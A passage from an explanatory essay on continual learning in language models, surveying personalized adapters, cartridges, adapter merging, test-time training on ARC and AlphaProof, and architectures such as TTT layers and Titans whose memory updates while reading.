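In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a separate adapter on each user's history. They called the method One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User and tested it on Llama 2 7B with 100 users who had long histories. The tasks included guessing which tag a user would give a film and writing a headline as that user would. They had already trained the base model on other people's examples of each task, so any gain came from the personal data. The table shows four of the seven tasks.

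| Task and measure | No personal data | Profile in prompt | Adapter alone | Profile and adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Choosing a citation, accuracy | 65.9% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 77.2% |
| Product ratings, mean error (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.205 |
| Headlines, word overlap with the user's own | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.189 |

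Adding the adapter to the profile improved results on every task in the table, but the adapter alone did much worse than the profile at choosing citations. Simple retrieval also did well. With four relevant items from the user's history in the prompt, the model got 62.2% of the film tags right, more than with the adapter alone. But retrieval depends on finding relevant items. When the researchers left only the 100 least relevant items in each history, the model did worse at choosing citations with retrieval than with no personal data. The adapter's citation score did not drop, though its scores on other tasks fell somewhat.

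Training an adapter takes about 20 seconds per user with a model of this size. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, cut this to 0.57 seconds by using a second network to generate the adapter. This network takes a numerical summary of the user's profile and outputs the entries of A and B for every layer. During training, the program attaches the generated adapter to the language model, tests it on what the user did next, and uses the error to adjust the generating network. After training on many users, the network can generate an adapter for someone new.

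Across three classification tasks, the generated adapters averaged 58.0%, compared with 56.5% for a profile in the prompt, 57.5% for the user's full history in the prompt, and 56.8% for individually trained adapters. For users unlike those in training, the generated adapters scored about two points higher than a profile in the prompt, but the text they produced was slightly less like the user's than text written with the full history in the prompt. These gains are small. The clearer benefit was speed, as the model answered in 40 milliseconds, compared with 462 when it had to read a full history.

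It is also unclear how much of the gain came from information about the person. For the unfamiliar users, shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, which is about the accuracy without personalization, but random profiles lowered it only to 57.0%.

### Turning a document into an adapter

The same approach works for documents. Self-distillation can train a model to answer as if a document were in its context, but each document needs its own training run. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate a document's adapter in one pass. On a reading test, Gemma 2 2B with a generated adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in its context. Generating the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results.

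The method can also handle documents longer than the model's context window. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. The network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet its adapters let the model recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of the model's window. As a side effect, the adapted model may treat every later question as being about the document.

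*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports generated adapters that work better than earlier ones, but still not as well as putting the full document in context. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from an unseen document, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The developers had not yet tested the adapters on real tasks.

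Adapters also have limited capacity. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained them on invented telephone directories and found that recall fell as the number of entries grew, and fell sooner in adapters with lower ranks. On multiple-choice questions about long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.4% with an adapter and 70.2% with the text in context.

### Cartridges

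As a language model processes text, it stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. The key is used to calculate how relevant that token is to each later token, and the value holds the information passed on to later tokens. This store grows with the length of the text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 GB to store the keys and values for 128,000 tokens.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace it with a much smaller trained store, which they call a cartridge. They make one as follows.

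1. They freeze the model and copy the keys and values of the document's opening tokens, between 128 and 8,192 of them.
2. The model reads the document in short pieces and holds conversations with itself about each piece. General instructions tell it to ask questions, summarize or find uses for the material.
3. A training program adjusts the copied keys and values until the model, with only the cartridge, gives nearly the same probabilities for each word of those conversations as it does with the piece in context.

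Training on the conversations is essential. When the researchers trained cartridges only to predict the document's text, the model could recite the document almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions badly.

On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of putting the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about tenfold for questions on medical records to a hundredfold for questions on research papers. The researchers also made a cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material, for a model with a 128,000-token context window. The model translated better with the cartridge than with as much of the textbook as would fit in the window.

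Cartridges damaged the model's other knowledge less than LoRA did. As the researchers enlarged a LoRA adapter for the textbook to about 1 GB, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a cartridge of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%.

Training a good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. That training time is reasonable for a tax manual that a whole firm consults, but hardly for an inbox that changes every hour. A cartridge also stores a given text without making the model better at learning the next one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also found that cartridges did little to help a model learn new tasks.

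### Style without learning

An adapter trained on the manager's emails might make the bookkeeping agent write like him, but it would not make the agent better at closing the books. If he changed his mind, somebody would have to collect new examples and train the adapter again. Both personalization studies tested each user on one task at a time, so they don't show that an adapter trained on someone's emails would help with their invoices.

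In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a personal adapter for each of 150 people on web pages from that person's search history, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each adapter reduced the model's prediction error on unseen pages from that person's history by 0.380 nats per token. The reduction on other people's pages was about 0.27, so most of what the adapter had learned was not personal.

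The participants had also answered 36 general-knowledge questions. The adapters made the model more likely to give correct answers, but after the researchers corrected for a bias towards common phrases, its choices matched each participant's no more often than before. When a participant had answered wrongly, the adapter moved the model away from that mistake. The training also weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, and when it had to answer by letter, it did no better than chance.

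### Pooling what adapters learn

Keeping adapters separate prevents one user's personalization from overwriting another's, but it also keeps what an agent learns at one firm from reaching any other. Patel's argument for a sudden jump relies on copies of a model pooling what they learn, so personal adapters would contribute to that jump only if developers could combine them.

The obvious way to combine adapters is to add or average their changes to the weights. But if one firm's adapter raises a weight by 0.4 and another's lowers it by 0.2, the average is a rise of 0.1, which suits neither. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. Simple merging cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%. More careful methods roughly preserved the mathematics score and lost less in programming. Back and colleagues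 gave each adapter the contents of one research paper and merged only the adapters that a question required, using a method designed to reduce interference. The answers still got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five.

Better engineering can recover much of the performance lost when adapters are merged. In *HydraOpt* (2025), the best earlier method for merging five adapters lowered average performance by 13.2%, while a new method that used about half the original storage lowered it by 1.4%. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) reports that training adapters with merging in mind raised the average accuracy of merged Llama 2 7B adapters from 47.2% to 58.5%. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses and weights up to 20 adapters for each input instead of merging them permanently, and found little destructive interference. This depends on choosing the right adapters.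 When Back and colleagues selected an adapter by its similarity to the question, the result could be worse than with one adapter holding everything.

Developers could instead distil the adapters back into the shared model by training it to imitate each adapted version on that user's work. Self-distillation has added three skills in turn to one model. Doing this for thousands of users would be harder because they want incompatible things, so the shared model's input would have to identify the user. It would make more sense to pool the general part of what each adapter has learned and keep the personal part separate. The search-history study suggests that the general part may be large, but its adapters did not separate the two. Some users would also refuse to have their adapters pooled because they want their data kept private, which is one reason Tan and colleagues proposed personal adapters.

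### When the base model changes

An adapter is a correction to particular weights. If the provider releases a new model with different weights, the old correction no longer suits them, and if the new matrices have different dimensions, the software cannot even add it. A cartridge has the same problem because its keys and values are specific to one model. Notes and old emails remain usable, so a provider that kept them can build new adapters from them.

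Retraining adapters for a million users at 20 seconds each would take one machine about 231 days. A generating network could produce them in less than a week, but the provider would first have to train that network for the new model. *Internalizer* reduces that training by sharing most of the generating network across base models and training only thin input and output layers for each. Until the provider rebuilds the adapters, an upgrade that improves the agent's general skill also removes the personalization stored in its weights.

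## Training on a single new problem while solving it

A system can also train an adapter for a single problem, use it to produce an answer and delete it minutes later. This is one form of test-time training, updating some of a model's weights while it works on a particular input. (The term also covers networks with layers that update while reading any text.) The best-known early success came on puzzles where memorized knowledge helps little.

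### A puzzle with a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but strips of three squares are enough to show the idea:

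- red, blue, white → white, blue, red
- green, green, yellow → yellow, green, green
- blue, white, white → white, white, blue

The first pair fits the rule "swap red and white". The second pair contains neither colour but still changes, so the rule must be to reverse the strip. If the new strip is yellow, red, blue, the answer is blue, red, yellow.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues trained a language model separately on each puzzle.

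1. It withholds one of the pairs and makes a practice puzzle, in which the model must predict the withheld output from the other pairs. Three pairs give three practice puzzles.
2. It makes up to 250 practice puzzles by reordering the pairs, exchanging colours, and rotating or flipping the grids. Standing the strips on end, for example, turns the rule into "reverse from top to bottom".
3. It trains a LoRA adapter on these puzzles.
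4. The adapted model answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle. The program turns the answers back and takes a vote, first within each transformation and then across all of them. ARC allows two attempts, so it submits the top two.
5. It discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

The process took about seven minutes per puzzle on one Nvidia A100 chip. The main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. It solved 18.3% of ARC's 400 public validation puzzles without test-time training, and 47.1% with test-time training and voting. Combining it with another team's model and a program that searches for rules written as code raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. On puzzles that ARC's organizers keep hidden, the combined system scored only 47.5%.

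A 1-billion-parameter model solved 29 of 80 puzzles with the full method, about six times as many as without test-time training. Without the rotations, flips and colour changes, it solved 13. When it was trained on single pairs, with no other examples in its context, it solved 18. Training the model to infer a rule from examples therefore helped much more than training it to apply the rule.

The method also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, but the gains were smaller. With ten examples of each task, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy rose by 20 points or more on some tasks with clear structural rules, such as matching brackets, but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which takes step-by-step calculation.

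### ARC scores at the end of 2026

Other methods soon overtook these results. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024. It was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering.

Test-time training remained useful for very small systems. CompressARC trains a network on one puzzle at a time, with no pretraining, and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. It won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, which runs the contests.

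ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", which can mean changing the model's weights or only making better use of the context.

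ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to learn by acting. Scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. In December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a similar harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

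These harnesses change the model's context but not its weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weights fixed. Its harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Text and code now let models learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, as test-time training let them adapt to the first ARC puzzles. This fits Amodei's view that in-context learning can achieve a lot, though the games are short and give clear feedback.

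### Practising on variants of a theorem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies test-time training to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains, while a search program explores the most promising steps.

If the search fails, AlphaProof generates many variants of the theorem, some simpler and some more general. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. The system tries to prove the variants, Lean checks the attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network, which may eventually become able to prove the original.

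*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on each problem while solving it raised the share of problems solved in two competition sets by 15 percentage points over search alone. The search used 12 hours per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, while the training used hundreds of TPU-days, so the comparison does not show that training beats search given the same amount of computation. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard after several days of computation.

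### Training for one exceptional answer

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared training and search on equal terms. Its method, TTT-Discover, tries to beat the best known solution to a single problem, for example by writing a faster program. In each of 50 rounds, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates an adapter. The method then returns the best solution from any round. A run costs about $500.

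Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt an advantage of roughly

advantage = e^(β × score) / (average of e^(β × score)) − 1

where a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. GRPO would give them advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the formula gives about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middling attempt too. This would be a bad way to train a bookkeeper, who has to do decent work every day, but it suits a model that needs to succeed only once.

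The method lowered the best known upper bound in a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Its program for a calculation used to predict protein structures ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a contest. Its programs would have won two past programming competitions, and it beat the best published score for removing noise from measurements of gene activity. It did not set a record on a second mathematical inequality or in another chip-programming contest.

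The researchers also tested the protein program with parts of the method removed. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each version.

| | Builds on earlier solutions | Starts afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Updates the weights | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Leaves the weights fixed | 2,061 | 5,352 |

All four versions made the same number of attempts. Training cut the time by about 40% when combined with the saved solutions, a kind of external memory, but achieved almost nothing without them. In this experiment, two kinds of learning that often look like alternatives worked much better together.

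### Practice, a check and a fresh start

All these systems can generate relevant practice and check it reliably. The ARC program rearranges the puzzle's examples and checks its answers against a withheld grid. AlphaProof invents variants of the problem and checks its proofs with Lean. TTT-Discover works on the problem itself repeatedly and can check its attempts by timing a program. It needs a score that improves by degrees, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which failures came close. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with only pass-or-fail results, and those with no reliable check, to future work.

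The bookkeeping agent could meet these conditions for the month-end close by practising on earlier months whose books already match the bank statements. It could not meet them for its emails, because no program can check those.

The systems also don't have to keep what they learn. Suppose the agent trains overnight on January's close and becomes worse at payroll. Nobody uses this temporary model for payroll, and if the firm deletes the adapter in the morning, the agent's payroll work returns to normal because the original weights never changed. Developers can therefore train much more aggressively than they could if the model had to keep doing other work.

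Deleting the adapter also deletes the new skill, so in February the agent starts from the same point as in January. Likewise, the ARC model does no better on its 400th puzzle than it would have if that puzzle had come first. Because it keeps nothing new, it avoids lasting forgetting, as a model with frozen weights does.

### What happens when the updates are kept

The firm could save each adapter and reload it when the same problem came back, a situation the Continual-ARC benchmark tests. But separately saved adapters would not help with new problems, because for that the updates have to accumulate in shared weights.

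Akyürek and colleagues tested a version of this by training one adapter on all the puzzles at once. With this shared adapter, their small model solved 22 of the 80 ARC puzzles, compared with 29 when each puzzle had its own. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shared adapter did better than separate ones. They suggest that ARC puzzles interfere with each other because they look alike, so the model cannot easily tell which rule to apply. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have different written instructions, and practice on one can help with another. For example, training on logic problems about five objects helped with those about three.

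The same conflict arose in the two-weight model on tasks A and C, and the same remedy seems to work here. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one small network from scratch on all the puzzles together, but gave each puzzle its own learned label as an extra input. The network scored 44%, so shared weights can hold many rules if an input identifies which rule applies.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe another experiment, in which reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem improved a model's results on other problems from the same collection. SOAR, another system that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, fine-tunes a language model on its own attempts to write programs that solve the puzzles. This raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

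In the largest example, AlphaProof's main training, the network learned from attempts at about 80 million formal statements before it tried any competition problem, and it kept the updates. By the end of this training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a search of only 300 steps, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. The same kind of reinforcement learning therefore produces a temporary skill when the system discards the updates and a lasting, general one when it keeps them.

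However, AlphaProof's main training mixes problems from many areas of mathematics, and the shared adapter and Vakde's network also train on many puzzles together. Mixing protects old knowledge as replay does. An agent at work gets its problems one after another and may not see one kind again for months. The results for SEAL, and for vision-language models trained on a long series of tasks, suggest that keeping every update would cause such an agent to forget. Updates that reward a single exceptional answer, as TTT-Discover's do, would probably be especially risky to keep.

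### A skill that lasts for one problem

Test-time training produces real learning while it lasts. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model had the same ten examples in its context with and without training, so the improvement came from the change in its weights. TTT-Discover likewise found solutions that the same model missed without training, given the same number of attempts. But a bookkeeper has acquired a skill only if doing this month's close makes next month's go better, and none of the systems that discard their updates improves from one problem to the next in this way.

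These successes favour the view that continual learning is a family of partial capabilities. They show powerful learning from experience in mathematics, programming and puzzles without persistent memory, personalization or any solution to forgetting. Keeping the updates would require a way to protect old abilities, while using the method for work such as correspondence would require a way to judge the results. Progress on one of these problems need not bring progress on the other, which also supports this view.

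## Networks whose memory changes as they read

Some networks train part of themselves on the text they are reading. The text supplies the training signal, so they need no practice problems or outside check. Most of these designs began as ways to handle long documents efficiently. Several of their designers also present them as steps towards continual learning, because they automatically move information from the context into weights, which ordinary language models cannot do.

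### A growing list and a fixed-size memory

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers keep the growing list of keys and values that a cartridge replaces. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of the knowledge from training. Attention recalls details almost perfectly because it never overwrites anything. But it compares each new token with the whole list, so each token takes more computation than the one before.

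A memory of fixed size takes the same work per token however long the text is, but it soon has to write new material over old. One common version stores its contents in a matrix M and updates it by the delta rule:

M ← M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

Here k is a key, v is the value to store with it, and η is the step size. Mk is what the memory currently returns for k, so Mk − v is the error, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. The update is the same gradient step that trained the two-weight model, except that the network takes it while reading.

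Suppose M starts at (0, 0), the key (1, 0) stands for the builder, and the value 2 stands for his two unpaid invoices. The memory returns 0, an error of −2, and a step of size 0.5 moves M to (1, 0). A second mention of the same fact moves it to (1.5, 0). Then the text mentions the bakery, whose key is (0.6, 0.8) and which has no unpaid invoices. The memory returns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 instead of 0, so the step subtracts 0.45 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves M at (1.23, −0.36). This improves the answer for the bakery from 0.9 to 0.45 but lowers the builder's from 1.5 to 1.23, further from the correct value of 2.

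Interference occurs again, this time inside the memory. The builder's answer would not have changed if the bakery's key had been (0, 1), but at most two keys of length two can avoid overlapping, compared with 1,000 keys of length 1,000. Attention would have added the bakery to its list and left the builder's entry unchanged.

### TTT layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the matrix with a small model that trains on each token. Their TTT (test-time training) layer takes a gradient step on

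loss = ‖f(Kx; W) − Vx‖²

where x is the token's representation, f is the small model and W its weights. The matrices K and V pick out which aspects of the token to use as the key and the value. The layer's output is f(Qx; W), where Q picks out what to look up. In TTT-Linear, f is essentially one matrix, and the layer is a close relative of the delta rule. In TTT-MLP, f is a two-layer network.

Ordinary training sets K, V, Q and the starting value of W so that the memory's updates help the whole network predict the next token. While the trained network reads, only W changes. The network computes the updates for 16 tokens at once to save time.

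Sun and colleagues trained TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular network with a fixed-size memory. At 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer did about equally well. Mamba's predictions stopped improving after 16,000 tokens, while those of the transformer and both TTT models kept improving. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear but ran much more slowly, and Sun and colleagues left open whether richer memories would justify the extra time.

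### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google gave the memory more control over what it stores. It follows two equations:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The loss ℓ is the squared error in recalling a token's value from its key. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, measures surprise, since it is large when the memory is badly wrong, and θ sets how strongly the memory responds. The momentum term, ηₜSₜ₋₁, carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The network erases a share α of the old memory at each step. It computes new values of η, θ and α for every token.

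In the example, the last mention of the builder changed the memory by (0.5, 0), and the bakery alone would change it by (−0.27, −0.36). If η is 0.5, momentum adds (0.25, 0), so S is (−0.02, −0.36). If α is 0.1, the old memory shrinks from (1.5, 0) to (1.35, 0), and adding S gives a new memory of (1.33, −0.36).

Forgetting makes room for new material but limits how long the memory lasts. With α fixed at 0.001, 37% of an item would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The network can slow this loss by setting α close to zero while it reads something unimportant, but a memory of fixed size has to lose something eventually.

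Titans combines this memory with attention to recent text. In the version that did best on long documents, the model retrieves material relevant to the current passage from memory and applies attention to both. The models had 170 million to 760 million parameters and trained on passages of 4,000 tokens. At the largest size, this version averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival that combined attention with a fixed-size memory.

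The gap was much wider when the models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. On the hardest of three such tests, Titans scored 95.2% and its memory without attention scored 80.6%, while three other fixed-memory networks, including a TTT model, scored zero. Removing the forgetting term cut the memory's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead cut it to 87.1%. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans works on texts of more than 2 million tokens. A small version fine-tuned for BABILong, a test with facts scattered through very long documents, beat much larger general models, including GPT-4.

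*Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt Titans from its published description because no code had been released, and found several design choices unspecified. The rebuilt model did not always beat established alternatives, which the paper attributes to the way Titans divides its input into chunks. Adding the memory did consistently improve on attention alone, so the results support the basic idea more than the size of the original gains.

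### Parts that update at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats every part of a network as a memory that updates at its own rate. A transformer has only the two extremes, since attention updates with every token and the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper's architecture, Hope, adds a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at rates in between. A block with interval C stays fixed for C tokens while it collects corrections, then applies them together.

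A model might have three blocks that update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. If the fastest block loses the builder's invoices while the model reads about the bakery, a slower one may still hold them. The researchers argue that training can also link the blocks' starting weights, so that one block can restore knowledge that another has lost.

Hope also contains a component that learns how to modify its own update rule. The researchers tested Hope on learning a new language, learning new categories in stages, answering questions about unfamiliar text and handling long documents, and they call the results promising. These tests come closer to continual learning than the tests of the other designs, though Bing Liu saw no breakthrough in the design.

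The brain's range of timescales inspired Hope's design, but Hope models only the changes that stabilize a memory during and soon after learning. Behrouz and colleagues leave aside the later replay of memories during sleep, although they consider it at least as important. Different update rates also don't guarantee that the model retains anything after it finishes a document. In one version of the design, each faster block resets to a learned starting point whenever the slower block's context ends. The paper classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, in which knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed".

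### Training on the next token itself

TTT layers and Titans train each memory layer on its own objective, which may not match what the whole network needs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the memory directly on the network's main objective, predicting the next token.

The model is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, a gradient step on its prediction errors updates feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from the original training.

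The original training also includes this procedure. The model updates itself as it reads each training text, and its starting weights are adjusted to reduce the errors it makes along the way. In a small experiment on models without attention, the updates barely helped a model trained without them, while one trained with them predicted text almost as well as a model with full attention.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two leading networks with simpler fixed-size memories, did worse relative to the transformer as texts grew longer. It also read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. The main drawback was that training took 3.4 times as long at the usual length of 8,000 tokens.

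The results were different for exact recall. The table shows how often three of the 3-billion-parameter models found a pass key hidden in a text. The last row gives the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token attention window.

| Length of text, in tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention window only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
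| Attention window and updated weights | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of text in the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The updated weights did not help the model find the key, since it succeeded only about as often as the key lay within the window. Tandon and colleagues also tested an earlier TTT design that resembles Titans, and it found the key in 43% of 16,000-token texts. This result casts some doubt on the much higher scores reported for Titans, although the two designs differ in their memories and training.

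The updates helped with prediction, since the same transformer without them fell furthest behind full attention at 128,000 tokens. But they don't explain all of the model's advantage over full attention, because some of it was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because their model's weights have to suit only the current part of a text, while full attention's weights have to suit every later part.

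They expected this loss of detail, and compare it to remembering the ideas from a first lecture on machine learning but not the lecturer's first word. A bookkeeping agent with such a memory might learn from a year of emails how the builder usually explains late payment, but be unable to give the number of the disputed invoice. So even persistent memory, which looks like a single component, has parts, and a mechanism can supply some of them without the others.

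### Adding the memory to an existing model

TTT layers usually require training a new model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning part of an existing model into the memory. The method updates the last matrix in some of the model's feed-forward layers after each chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens. The model keeps its full attention, so it can still look up details.

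The update is simpler than the delta rule:

W ← W + ηVᵀZ

Z contains the layer's internal activity for each token in the chunk, which serves as the keys, and V contains the values. The rule adds new key-value pairs regardless of what the memory already returns. A program can therefore compute the changes for many chunks at once and then add them up in order, but the rule doesn't stop repeated material from building up.

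Earlier designs usually made the memory reproduce the current token. Feng and colleagues make it store information about the tokens that follow. If a text contains "flour supplier Miller" and later repeats "flour supplier", a memory that stored "Miller" under "supplier" helps predict the next word, while one that stored "supplier" under "supplier" does not. They proved this advantage for a simplified case and found that removing the information about later tokens hurt results on long texts.

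Qwen3-4B received about 35 billion tokens of further training with the memory, and an otherwise identical model received the same training without it. On RULER, a set of long-document tests, the memory raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000, a length beyond those used in training. At 4,000 tokens the score fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. At 64,000 tokens, the memory raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.7.

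These gains are modest, and the models also used full attention. Feng and colleagues found larger gains in 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 8,000-token texts. Adding the memory to a model with full attention raised its score at 16,000 tokens from 6.6% to 20.0%, though both scores are low.

Other researchers are still changing what such a memory stores. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own state after seeing the next token as the target. *Select-TTT* (2026) updates the memory selectively, depending on what the model needs to look up.

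Larger models already use simpler relatives of these memories. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a large-scale test of Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H as a large-scale test of Mamba 2. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models updates its weights as it reads.

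### When the text ends

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts or recalls things within one long text, though some researchers claim much more. Feng and colleagues' program restores the original weights at the end of each document, to keep information from leaking into the next one, even though they describe their method as a step towards models that learn from an unbounded stream of experience, as people do. Sun and colleagues also start every text from the same weights. In both cases the memory is lost when the text ends, as it was with the temporary adapters for puzzles.

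*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Qwen3-8B with an In-Place memory on a series of unrelated tasks and found no steady improvement. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers reset the memory after each input. The result confirms that reading long texts well does not produce lasting learning, but it does not show what would happen if the memory were kept between inputs.

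There is some evidence that keeping the changes to a network's memory could help. Tandon and colleagues describe a study in which a robot's control network kept training on video of its workstation, and improved much more when the researchers did not reset it. But a robot at one workstation sees much the same scene from day to day, while an accounting agent moves between clients, and its work on one could overwrite what it learned about another.

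Saving the memory for each user would be simple in principle. The provider would store the updated weights at the end of a session and load them at the start of the next. In Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model, there are 88 million of these weights, which take up about 176 MB at two bytes each. A million users would need 176 TB. That is affordable, but each user's memory would be about five times the size of the 35 MB adapter for GPT-3, a model about 230 times as large. The server would also have to run different feed-forward weights for each user, without the savings that come from an adapter's thin matrices.

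Nobody designed the memory to last, which is a harder problem. An agent that read 50,000 tokens a day would read 12.5 million in a working year, about a hundred times the longest text in Tandon and colleagues' experiments. The starting weights and update rules come from training on single documents, so they may not suit a year of correspondence. A malicious or mistaken email would also change the weights, and the manager could not find and delete that change as he could a note.

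The fixed layers in Tandon and colleagues' design protect what the model knew before release, but nothing similar stops what it reads in October from overwriting what it learned in March. Slower blocks, like those in Hope, might delay this loss. Replay would be more reliable, but the provider would have to keep the old emails, and the agent could then simply search them for facts. A saved memory would therefore be worth having only if it provided something search does not, such as the manager's ability to spot a suspicious entry, and these experiments did not test for that.

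## The case for one general mechanism: learning how to learn

In most of the systems described so far, the designers chose which weights could change, how far each could move and when to discard the result. Meta-learning trains a system to become good at learning and leaves such decisions to that training.

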